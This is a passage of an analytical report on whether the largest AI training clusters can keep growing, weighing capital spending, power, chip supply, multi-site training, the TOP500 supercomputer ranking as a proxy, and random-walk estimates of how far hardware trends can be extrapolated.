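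### Whether the hardware pace would survive

All of these calculations assume that chips would keep improving at the same rate after spending stopped growing. They might not, because rising sales help pay for the research that makes each generation better. If sales level off, research budgets may too, and chips could improve by less than 1.4x a year. The two-year rule would then overestimate growth even in the long run.

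Lower prices could hide this for a while, but a company can eliminate chip makers' margins from its costs only once. One estimate in the discussion below *Slowdown After 2028* is that these margins account for at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing a 60% margin would let a fixed budget buy 2.5 times as much hardware, equivalent to a little under three years of progress at 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's figures show a similar gap between chips that companies buy and chips they design themselves. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because the comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of a market price.

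## Whether money, power and chip supply can keep adding chips

The three views of cluster growth differ mainly on the number of chips. Better chips alone make the leading cluster about 2.6 times as fast every two years. The rest of the growth has come from installing more chips, which takes more money, more electricity and more of the chip factories' output.

Pilz and colleagues calculated how much more by extending the growth rates they had measured up to March 2025:

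| June | Chips | H100-equivalents (FP16) | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 0.6 gigawatts | $14 billion |
| 2028 | 800,000 | 3 million | 2 gigawatts | $50 billion |
| 2030 | 2 million | 20 million | 9 gigawatts | $200 billion |

Buildings would add about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion for 9 gigawatts in 2030. Pilz and colleagues expect builders to find the money and the chips. They see power as the main obstacle, since 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors.

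So far builders are ahead of this schedule. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. Both the power and the cost are nearly twice what the trend implied for June 2026, even after adding buildings to the trend's hardware cost.

### Money

Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

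Spending growth of 77% a year is almost enough to keep the chip count on its trend. If the cost per chip rises about 1.18x a year, as Pilz and colleagues' figures imply, then 1.77x as much money buys 1.5x as many chips. They measured growth of 1.6x a year in the chip count of the leading clusters.

It is less clear how long spending can grow at this rate, because it is growing much faster than the cash that pays for it. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, grew about 23%. If these trends continue, capital spending will overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the five companies' combined free cash flow, the difference between the two,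 will turn negative.

Epoch AI's trend lines showed free cash flow turning negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. But The Next Web reported that the building boom had already pushed both companies into negative free cash flow by late October 2026. Keel Infra, a data center company's newsletter, puts Alphabet's quarterly figure at minus $5.9 billion, its first negative one since it became a public company.

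The five companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in the same Next Web report, although this total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet accounts for $811 billion, according to Keel Infra. These commitments make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but they leave less room for new projects if revenue falls short.

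Outside investors have covered the shortfall so far. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion in debt and equity by early June 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

The five companies' need for outside money would grow quickly if their spending and cash flow both stayed on trend. If each was about $750 billion a year when spending caught up with cash flow, the companies would need roughly $160 billion from outside in the first year, $660 billion in the second and $1.6 trillion in the third. Investors could probably supply the first amount easily, and the second is close to the pace of early 2026. The third, for the year starting in late 2028, looks very hard to raise unless AI revenue makes cash flow grow faster. This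 fits the forecasts of a slowdown in 2028 quite well.

The evidence on lending is encouraging for the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.

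Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading AI developers. That seems right, but the TPU deal is weaker evidence for later years. Lenders accepted Anthropic's credit risk without a guarantee for only 13% of the debt, so the rest depends on how much Broadcom can afford to guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would require up to about $700 billion at the price of the first deal.

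The Information argues instead that capital, not computing hardware, is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by NVIDIA's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which together imply an investment approaching $7 trillion. But the largest cluster needs only a small part of this industry-wide total, and one rich company could keep adding chips to its main site while smaller competitors run out of credit.

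### Power at one site

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record power capacity of a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. Epoch AI counts IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. The series starts with Google's Papillion site, at 237 megawatts in August 2024.

The estimates for the current record holder, Colossus 2, changed during November. On November 6, Epoch AI still ranked it second to New Carlisle in power, but the database update of November 23 puts it first. These are the five largest sites by power in the newer figures from Epoch AI:

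| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The revision raises the estimate for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which puts the record back on the seven-month trend line. The order of the top two could easily change again, given the error range of these estimates.

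From Papillion to Colossus 2, the power record grew 5.3-fold in 27 months, doubling about every year. The projects now under construction would slow that growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is 1.8 times the current record after a year and a half, or one doubling every 21 months. Epoch AI's list includes a planned site only after construction has started, and the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. A project that starts construction in 2027 could still surpass Fairwater in late 2028, so the list is a fair guide to early 2028 but a poor one for 2030.

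*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), a study by Epoch AI, estimated how much power the largest training runs would need by 2030. Its baseline was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. If training compute kept growing 4x a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama. The study expected three changes to cut the power needed by a factor of 24: chips that do 4 times as much work per watt, a switch to FP8 that doubles this, and runs that last 3 times as long. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

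The study then compared this run with the limits that power, chips, data and latency would set in 2030:

| Limit | Likely supply in 2030 | Largest possible training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
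| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the delay as signals pass through the model | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations falls within every range, though it is near the top of the range for a single campus. The study concluded that such a run was probably feasible, and that power would become a limit first, followed by chips.

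The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so 9 gigawatts is less than 1% of it, but supplying that much power to one campus is difficult. The country's largest power plant, the Grand Coulee dam, produces only 6.8 gigawatts, and the most recent plants above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. According to the study, a campus supplied by its own power plant or the local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts, about the projected demand of all the data centers in Northern Virginia.

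Builders have since begun to generate more of their own electricity. Keel Infra reports that Google's projects in Texas include a site with about 1.5 gigawatts of gas-fired engines. A planned $100 billion campus at a former uranium plant in Kentucky would have 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity and up to 4.6 gigawatts of new generation and battery storage, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026).

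Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks power will not be a problem in the United States at all. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, puts new supply from gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades at 20 gigawatts a year. On total supply, recent data fit his view better than the 2024 study, whose central estimate was 30 gigawatts for all AI data centers in the US by 2030. In November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the US, already had 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. But Patel's argument is much stronger for the industry than for a single cluster, because 20 gigawatts of new supply spread across the country does not provide 9 gigawatts at one site.

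### Chips, packaging and memory

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the supply of AI computing power, 3.3x and 2.5x a year. Epoch AI gives the higher one for total computing capacity since 2022, and Epoch AI gives the lower one for quarterly additions since 2024. Much of the difference comes from the starting year. Adding up the estimates for each type of chip gives the computing power sold in each quarter:

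| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 71,000 | |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 91,000 | 1.6x |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9x |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 4 million | 2.7x |

Sales grew about 3.2x a year from the first row of the table to the last, close to the higher rate. Unlike the lower rate, this average includes the surge of 2023, when ChatGPT and the H100 had just arrived. The last rate in the table is slightly too high because the data include chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024.

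The installed stock also grows faster than sales for a while after such a surge. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, because there were so few older chips. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will fall to about 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. A forecast from today should therefore start with about 2.5x. The true rate may be lower, since Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips start to add to the total.

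Clusters could therefore keep growing 2.5x a year without taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In August 2024 the largest site held about 2% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. Colossus 2 now holds about 3%, assuming sales grew 2.5x in 2026. The shares for the early years are slightly too high because the data leave out some manufacturers.

Supplying two million chips for one cluster also looks easier than it did in 2025. Pilz and colleagues expected the world to make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the largest cluster would use 1% to 27% of a year's output. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone was shipping about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, enough for such a cluster in less than eight months.

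Supply is much tighter for the industry as a whole. The 2024 study named two bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which uses stacked chips to feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Patel expects memory and the supply of processor dies to be the limits by 2030. Rental prices also suggest tight supply, since the hourly cost of a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's May newsletter.

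Ordinary computer memory, which comes from the same few manufacturers, has become scarce too. Alderson, a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He suspects that shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers explain most data center delays, and that the press often wrongly blames a lack of financing.

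A shortage like this raises chip prices, so the same budget buys fewer chips. But it hurts small buyers first. Supercomputer centers already have trouble getting parts, while suppliers give priority to companies that sign contracts for several years of output. Chip supply could slow the industry's growth well before it stops the richest company from enlarging its main cluster.

### Training across several sites

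A developer can get around the limits of one site by splitting a training run among several sites. In the simplest method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they calculated, average them and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

Data centers training a model together have to exchange changes to it in much less time than a training step takes. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, would have 160 terabits of changes to share at every step. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centers would be in line with the trend. At 4 petabits per second, sending the changes and receiving the averaged result would take less than a tenth of a second, while a training step usually takes several seconds. The study estimated that such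 links could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ operations, so bandwidth would be a smaller obstacle than power.

Developers have reportedly already trained single models across several data centers, though not at the largest scale as of June 2026. Pilz and colleagues name Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples.

A company can get more power for a training run by combining several sites. The five largest projects on Epoch AI's list, which should all be complete by 2028, add up to 9.1 gigawatts of IT power, about what Pilz and colleagues' trend requires for one cluster in 2030. They belong to five different companies, so nobody could use them all for one run. But OpenAI expects its own total to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. If it reached 12 gigawatts and used half for one training run, the run would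 have 6 gigawatts, which is the 2024 study's estimate of what the largest run would need in 2030.

Splitting a training run across sites removes the need to find all the power, money and chips in one place, but it doesn't reduce the total needed, and it requires expensive links between the sites. It also makes forecasts of cluster growth a less reliable guide to the growth of training runs. A run across four campuses uses four clusters by the usual definition, so the largest cluster's performance could slow to doubling every two years while the largest training run kept growing much faster. Pilz and colleagues expect that analysts may have to compare companies' total capacity instead of single clusters.

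### If the chip count stops growing in 2028

The table compares the other forecasts with a case in which clusters keep growing 2.5x a year until late 2028, after which the number of chips in the leading cluster stays constant. It starts from Colossus 2 in November 2026, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its figures are based on chips doing 1.4x more work per watt each year and on a cost of about $35 billion to equip a gigawatt of IT power, roughly the cost at New Carlisle.

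| Forecast | Late 2028 (H100-equivalents) | Late 2030 (H100-equivalents) | IT power in 2030 | Capital cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rule from now on | 3 million to 4.4 million | 6 million to 13 million | 1.3 to 2.9 gigawatts | $45 billion to $100 billion |
| 2.5x a year throughout | 9 million | 58 million | 13 gigawatts | $450 billion |
| 2.5x a year, then a constant number of chips | 9 million | 24 million | 5.2 gigawatts | $180 billion |
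| 2.5x a year, then a constant budget | 9 million | 18 million | 4 gigawatts | $140 billion |

If the chip count stays constant between 2028 and 2030, cluster performance still grows 2.6-fold, because each chip gets 1.6 times faster every year. The two-year rule then roughly matches the growth rate after 2028, but its performance estimate is still too low by a factor of about 2 to 4. The faster trend's estimate is too high by a factor of about 2.4.

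The power column helps show which forecasts are plausible for one site. A cluster on the faster trend would cost nearly half a trillion dollars and need 13 gigawatts, more than the 2024 study estimated any campus could get. It would almost certainly have to be spread over several sites, so it would no longer be one cluster. The cluster with a constant chip count would need 5.2 gigawatts, just above the top of the study's range for a single campus. Power limits are therefore likely to stop the number of chips at one site from growing at the current rate around 2028 to 2030, even if money and chips are still available.

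Sites now under construction would have more power than the two-year rule requires. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, while the rule gives 2.2 million to 2.8 million for that date. The rule would hold until then only if Hyperion and several other large projects were late or much smaller than planned.

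## Whether a supercomputer ranking can stand in for AI clusters

The two-year rule takes part of its growth rate from the TOP500, which ranks machines by their speed at a kind of arithmetic that AI training hardly uses. The list also leaves out most of the largest AI clusters. These faults would matter little if the ratio between the speeds of the leading AI cluster and the top supercomputer stayed the same. If the AI cluster were always ten times as fast, for example, both would grow at the same rate, and either could be used to predict the other. The test is therefore whether the ratio has changed.

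### Linpack rank and AI speed

Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud machine with H100 chips, and Japan's Fugaku, which has only CPUs, have similar Linpack scores of 561 and 442 petaFLOP/s. In 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), Pilz and colleagues put Eagle at 29 exaFLOP/s and Fugaku at 4.3, almost a sevenfold gap.

Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is an even clearer case. Its roughly 4,000 AMD chips offer 317 petaFLOP/s in FP64 and 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that it reached 221 petaFLOP/s on Linpack. That is half Fugaku's score, but Lux has more than four times Fugaku's FP8 speed.

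The mixed-precision variant of Linpack solves the equations quickly in a short number format, then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as an FP64 result. TOP500 published these scores for the four fastest supercomputers in June 2026:

| Machine | Linpack (exaflop/s) | Mixed-precision Linpack (exaflop/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6x |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2x |
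| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4x |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5x |

LineShine drops from first to fourth, and Aurora rises from fourth to second.

A machine's rank can also depend on which company made its chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest 2025 GPUs from AMD and NVIDIA. AMD's MI355X, the chip in Lux, is only 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 in FP16 but 63 times as fast in FP64. If Lux had used the same number of B300s, it would have lost about a tenth of its FP16 speed, but its FP64 peak would have been only about 5 petaFLOP/s, compared with a score of 2.86 petaFLOP/s for the last machine on the November 2026 list.

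These gaps had little effect on growth at the top of the list until 2024. In the six years from Summit to El Capitan, the top Linpack score rose 12-fold, and so did the FP16 peak, from 3.5 to about 44 exaFLOP/s. The US Department of Energy, which owns both machines, runs simulations that need FP64, which is probably why it kept buying chips that handle both FP64 and FP16 well.

That balance is unlikely to last, because NVIDIA's FP64 speeds are falling. The ratio of FP8 to FP64 speed has risen from 30 on the H100 to 125 on Blackwell and about 530 on Rubin. Replacing 100,000 H100s with as many Rubin GPUs would multiply a cluster's peak FP8 speed by 8.8 but halve its peak FP64 speed, so its Linpack score would probably fall.

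### Why shorter numbers help only once

A multiplier circuit combines each digit of one number with each digit of the other, so shorter numbers need much smaller circuits. This is the main reason that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed.

Each halving of numerical precision gives a one-time gain in performance, usually about 2x. Between about 2017 and 2025, developers moved from 32-bit toward 8-bit numbers. Two halvings multiply performance by about 4, or about 1.2x a year over those eight years. Once everyone has switched, that part of the growth ends, even if chips keep improving in other ways.

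The number formats used in training can be halved only a few more times. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Training makes a great many small corrections to the model's parameters, and a very coarse format rounds most of them away. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the parameters and use the short format only for the multiplications, but those need some accuracy too. Even going from 4 bits to 1 would be only two more halvings. At the usual doubling of speed per halving, that would be another factor of 4, or about three years of growth at the 1.6x a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for speed per chip.

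Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that these gains can continue. Pilz and colleagues left the gains out of their forecasts because they could not say whether developers would keep moving to lower precision.

Linpack has always used FP64, so the supercomputer record excludes the gains from lower-precision number formats. It therefore understates past growth in AI performance, but this is an advantage in a forecast for the 2030s, when it may no longer be possible to reduce precision further.

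### The clusters that are not on the list

Machines missing from the ranking have distorted its growth rate far more than numerical precision has. In March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips, each with an FP64 peak of 67 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 13.4 exaFLOP/s. If it had reached 63% of that peak on Linpack, as El Capitan did, it would have scored about 8.4 exaFLOP/s, nearly five times as much as the official No. 1. It would have led easily even at half that efficiency. The top speed would have doubled every 13 months from Summit to Colossus, compared with every 20 months from Summit to El Capitan, so this one omission moves the doubling time from one side of the two-year rule's range to the other.

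Colossus was not on the list because owners choose whether to submit their machines. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted in June 2025 that the machines used by xAI and OpenAI were absent. Running the Linpack benchmark (HPL) would take thousands of expensive chips away from paying work and require days of tuning. "There is no sense for any private AI system to run HPL," Julian Kunkel, a professor of high-performance computing at the University of Göttingen, said in Tom's Hardware's *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (2026). Pilz and colleagues add that companies like to hide the number and size of their clusters from competitors. Eagle, in seventh place, is one of the few company AI clusters on the list.

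The Next Platform (2025) points out that many machines never appear on the list even though their owners test them with Linpack when they are new.

The list also underrepresents China. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions, and Pilz and colleagues say Chinese submissions ended in 2022. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several unlisted machines of about an exaflop/s. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that two of them may have been faster than Frontier when it was the top US machine.

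LineShine's arrival in June 2026 ended this silence but did not restore the list's coverage of Chinese machines. TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big Chinese system appeared in November. The number of Chinese machines fell from 30 in June (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026) to 18 in November (Qazinform, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*, 2026), so at least 12 of the 27 machines that left the list between those dates were Chinese.

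One owner's decision to submit can also change the overall trend. The combined speed of the TOP500 list rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s in the six months to June 2026, and LineShine alone accounted for more than half of that rise. If its owner had withheld its results, as other Chinese owners did, growth that year would have looked much slower.

### The record-low turnover of November 2026

The November 2026 list has 27 new systems (5.4% of the total), down from 45 a year earlier and the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The ten fastest machines are the same as in June, and ITPro reports that none of them improved its score.

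The organizers blame AI companies' demand for scarce parts. They cite an estimate that five large US cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and conclude that growth has moved to what the industry calls AI factories.

AI demand may be slowing growth in the TOP500, which the two-year rule uses to predict AI growth, because chips and memory that go into an AI data center can't go into a university's supercomputer. If so, a forecaster who read the November list as a sign that computing progress was slowing would lower the forecast for AI clusters just when they were taking most of the hardware.

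One list is not much evidence, though. TOP500 also reported a record-low number of new machines in November 2020, before the AI boom and its shortages began, and owners were keeping supercomputers longer even before that. Some buyers may also be waiting for the next generation of machines, which the organizers expect to determine when the top of the list changes. Although growth was slow, the list's combined speed still rose 31% over the full year.

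### Why training reaches only part of the peak

Pilz and colleagues assume that AI training achieves 40% of a cluster's peak performance. Most of the shortfall comes from chips waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

A standard way to estimate the loss from memory is the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last term is the number of operations a job performs for each byte it moves. Take a hypothetical chip with a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second. A job that does 100 operations per byte can run at no more than 300 teraFLOP/s, or 30% of peak. A job would need to do at least 333 operations per byte to keep the chip fully busy.

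That threshold keeps rising because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that both the size and the bandwidth of GPU memory doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or about every 2.7 years on the top GPU of each year. On these top GPUs, FP16 operations per byte of bandwidth grew 30% a year. Even on them, a job limited entirely by memory bandwidth would have sped up only about 1.7x every two years, less than the doubling in the two-year rule.

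The same shortage appears in data-heavy scientific work. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku, the 2020 leader, on Linpack but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, which puts more strain on memory and the network.

AI training is usually affected less than this. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) treats large language model training as typically limited by arithmetic. It also warns that when memory is the limit, the standard "GPU utilization" reading can stay high while the useful arithmetic drops.

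Too little memory can also create extra arithmetic. In training, the forward pass makes a prediction and the backward pass calculates the corrections, which takes about twice as many operations. Storing all the intermediate results of the forward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again later. The chips then do four operations for every three that count toward utilization, so utilization can't exceed 75%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 Blackwell GPUs that reached 26% of peak by the usual count and 33% with the repeated work included.

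Networks cause further losses as clusters grow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that communication takes 10% to 15% of the time with only 64 GPUs, and that spreading a job randomly across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. Good engineering can limit these losses at a much larger scale, since Google's PaLM model reached 46% of peak performance on 6,144 TPUs.

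Colossus may run far below its peak performance. Constantin's (2026) *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to join Colossus 1, the original site, to its other data centers. The other two sites were more than ten miles away, and Colossus 1 contained several generations of NVIDIA chips, so the faster ones had to wait for the slower ones. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* cites a figure from The Information of about 11% of peak at Colossus, compared with about 40% at rival companies. At those rates, 200,000 chips at Colossus do the work of 55,000 at a rival. The 11% figure is secondhand, and it may be an average that includes idle time, which would make it lower than a measurement of a single run.

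SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly to run finished models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The last machine on Pilz and colleagues' trend line is therefore no longer a training cluster.

Losses like these make peak figures a poor guide to any single cluster, but they are too small to explain the gap between the competing growth rates. The drop from PaLM's 46% in 2022 to the 21% that Reflection AI reported in 2026 is unlikely to be an industry-wide trend, because the two models have very different designs. Even if it were, peak growth of 2.5x a year would mean that training speeds grew about 2.1x a year, which is more than 4x every two years.

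### What the ranking does well

The TOP500 has used the same benchmark for 33 years, and no record of AI clusters is nearly as long. Its scores are also measured. To get a good one, an owner has to make millions of processor cores and the links between them work together on one calculation, and adding up specifications can't show that they do. Dongarra told Tom's Hardware that an undisclosed system may well be faster for some AI work, but that without comparable public evidence this "remains a claim rather than a ranking".

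The main alternative itself depends on the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues took the list's entries from 2014 to 2024 and calculated how many AI chips each machine had by dividing its number of accelerator cores by the cores per chip. Without the list, their dataset would have far fewer public machines, the group it covers best.

Performance per watt also rose at a similar rate in both records. It grew 1.34x a year in the leading AI clusters, close to the 1.31x that Pilz and colleagues calculated for the most efficient TOP500 machines from 2013 to 2023. So the ranking has been a decent guide to how fast hardware improves, at least until efficiency gains on the list stalled after 2024.

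A supercomputer ranking is a much worse guide to how many chips a company will buy. Better benchmarks would not fix that, because companies can choose not to submit results. This is true of both the mixed-precision version of Linpack, which is closer to AI work, and MLPerf, a set of standard tests that times the training of actual AI models.

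## How many years ahead a hardware trend can be trusted

Forecasts from a growth rate become less reliable with each year they extend, even if the rate comes from the right machines. For the trends behind the two-year rule, the likely error exceeds a factor of three within about two to four years. The rule is therefore a rough guide to performance in 2028 or 2030, and close to a guess for 2036.

### A trend as a random walk

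Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on yearly cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. They went through the records year by year, fitted a trend to the most recent changes using only the data up to that year, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

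They describe progress as a random walk with drift. The model can be written for performance as well as cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of performance in period t, so equal growth factors add equal amounts to y, and every doubling adds 0.693. The drift μ is the average change in y per period, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

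People more often fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat departures from it as temporary noise. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so if a government buys an unusually large machine, the next forecast starts from that machine rather than from the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially for the next few years.

To forecast τ periods ahead, take the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m steps. The error of that forecast has a variance of roughly

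σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Each future period adds a shock with variance σ², so after τ periods the shocks contribute σ²τ to the variance of the forecast error. The drift is also uncertain, because it is estimated by averaging m past steps, and that average has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast repeats the error in the drift every period, so after τ periods the error is τ times as large and its variance is σ²τ²/m. A longer record makes the drift more certain but doesn't reduce the variance from future shocks.

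The forecaster has to estimate σ from the same few steps. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails. With four past steps, a 90% interval extends 2.35 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.64.

### Four steps of the TOP500

The No. 1 supercomputer's Linpack speed grew 3.08x, 2.49x, 1.58x and 1.26x in the four two-year steps from Summit in November 2018 to LineShine in November 2026. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.125, 0.914, 0.458 and 0.232, with a mean of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.409. The mean corresponds to growth of 1.98x every two years.

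For November 2028, one step ahead, τ is 1 and m is 4. The standard error is 0.409 × √(1 + 1/4), or 0.457, and 2.35 times that is 1.08. The interval for the logarithm therefore runs from −0.39 to 1.76, or from 0.67x to 5.8x as a growth factor. The same calculation works for later dates:

| Date | Steps ahead (τ) | Central forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | 1 | 2.0x | 0.67x to 5.8x |
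| November 2030 | 2 | 3.9x | 0.74x to 21x |
| November 2036 | 5 | 30x | 1.2x to 770x |

The two-year rule gives 4x to 9x for 2030 and 32x to 243x for 2036. Both ranges fall well inside the intervals, so the record is consistent with the rule, but also with many other growth rates.

The low end of the table is wrong because a record can't fall. The formula gives a 12% chance that the top speed in November 2028 will be lower than it is now, but the worst realistic outcome is that LineShine still leads. The error arises because the model treats shocks as equally likely in both directions and has no floor at 1x. The 12% is better read as the chance of no new record. This has happened before, when Tianhe-2 led the list with the same score in November 2013 and November 2015.

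Most of the intervals' width comes from estimating σ from only four steps. We can instead borrow σ from other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, with σ about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly drift. The No. 1 machine's drift of 0.34 a year gives a σ of 0.28 a year, or 0.39 over two years, close to the 0.41 from the four steps. With the borrowed σ, and the normal curve instead of Student's t, the intervals shrink to 0.96x to 4.1x for 2028 and 1.3x to 12x for 2030. These ranges may be fairer, but Farmer and Lafond's line comes from product costs, and a record machine's speed also depends on how much its owner spent.

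Another remedy is a longer record. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, the errors kept shrinking as m rose to 16, the longest window they report in detail. The TOP500 has 16 two-year steps between November 1994 and November 2026. They give average growth of 2.8x every two years and a four-year forecast of 7.7x, with an interval of 2.1x to 29x. The interval is proportionally narrower, but it is probably too high. A longer record helps only if the drift has stayed the same, and here the last three steps were all below 2.8x, while most of the fast ones came before 2013.

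The squared errors in the historical tests were also about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though fewer records were long enough to check this.

### What the formula leaves out

The random walk model has a constant drift and σ. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they argue that the errors they measured already include the breaks in their 53 records, and that these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair defense of the method for an average technology, but a weaker one for supercomputers, whose record contains several breaks.

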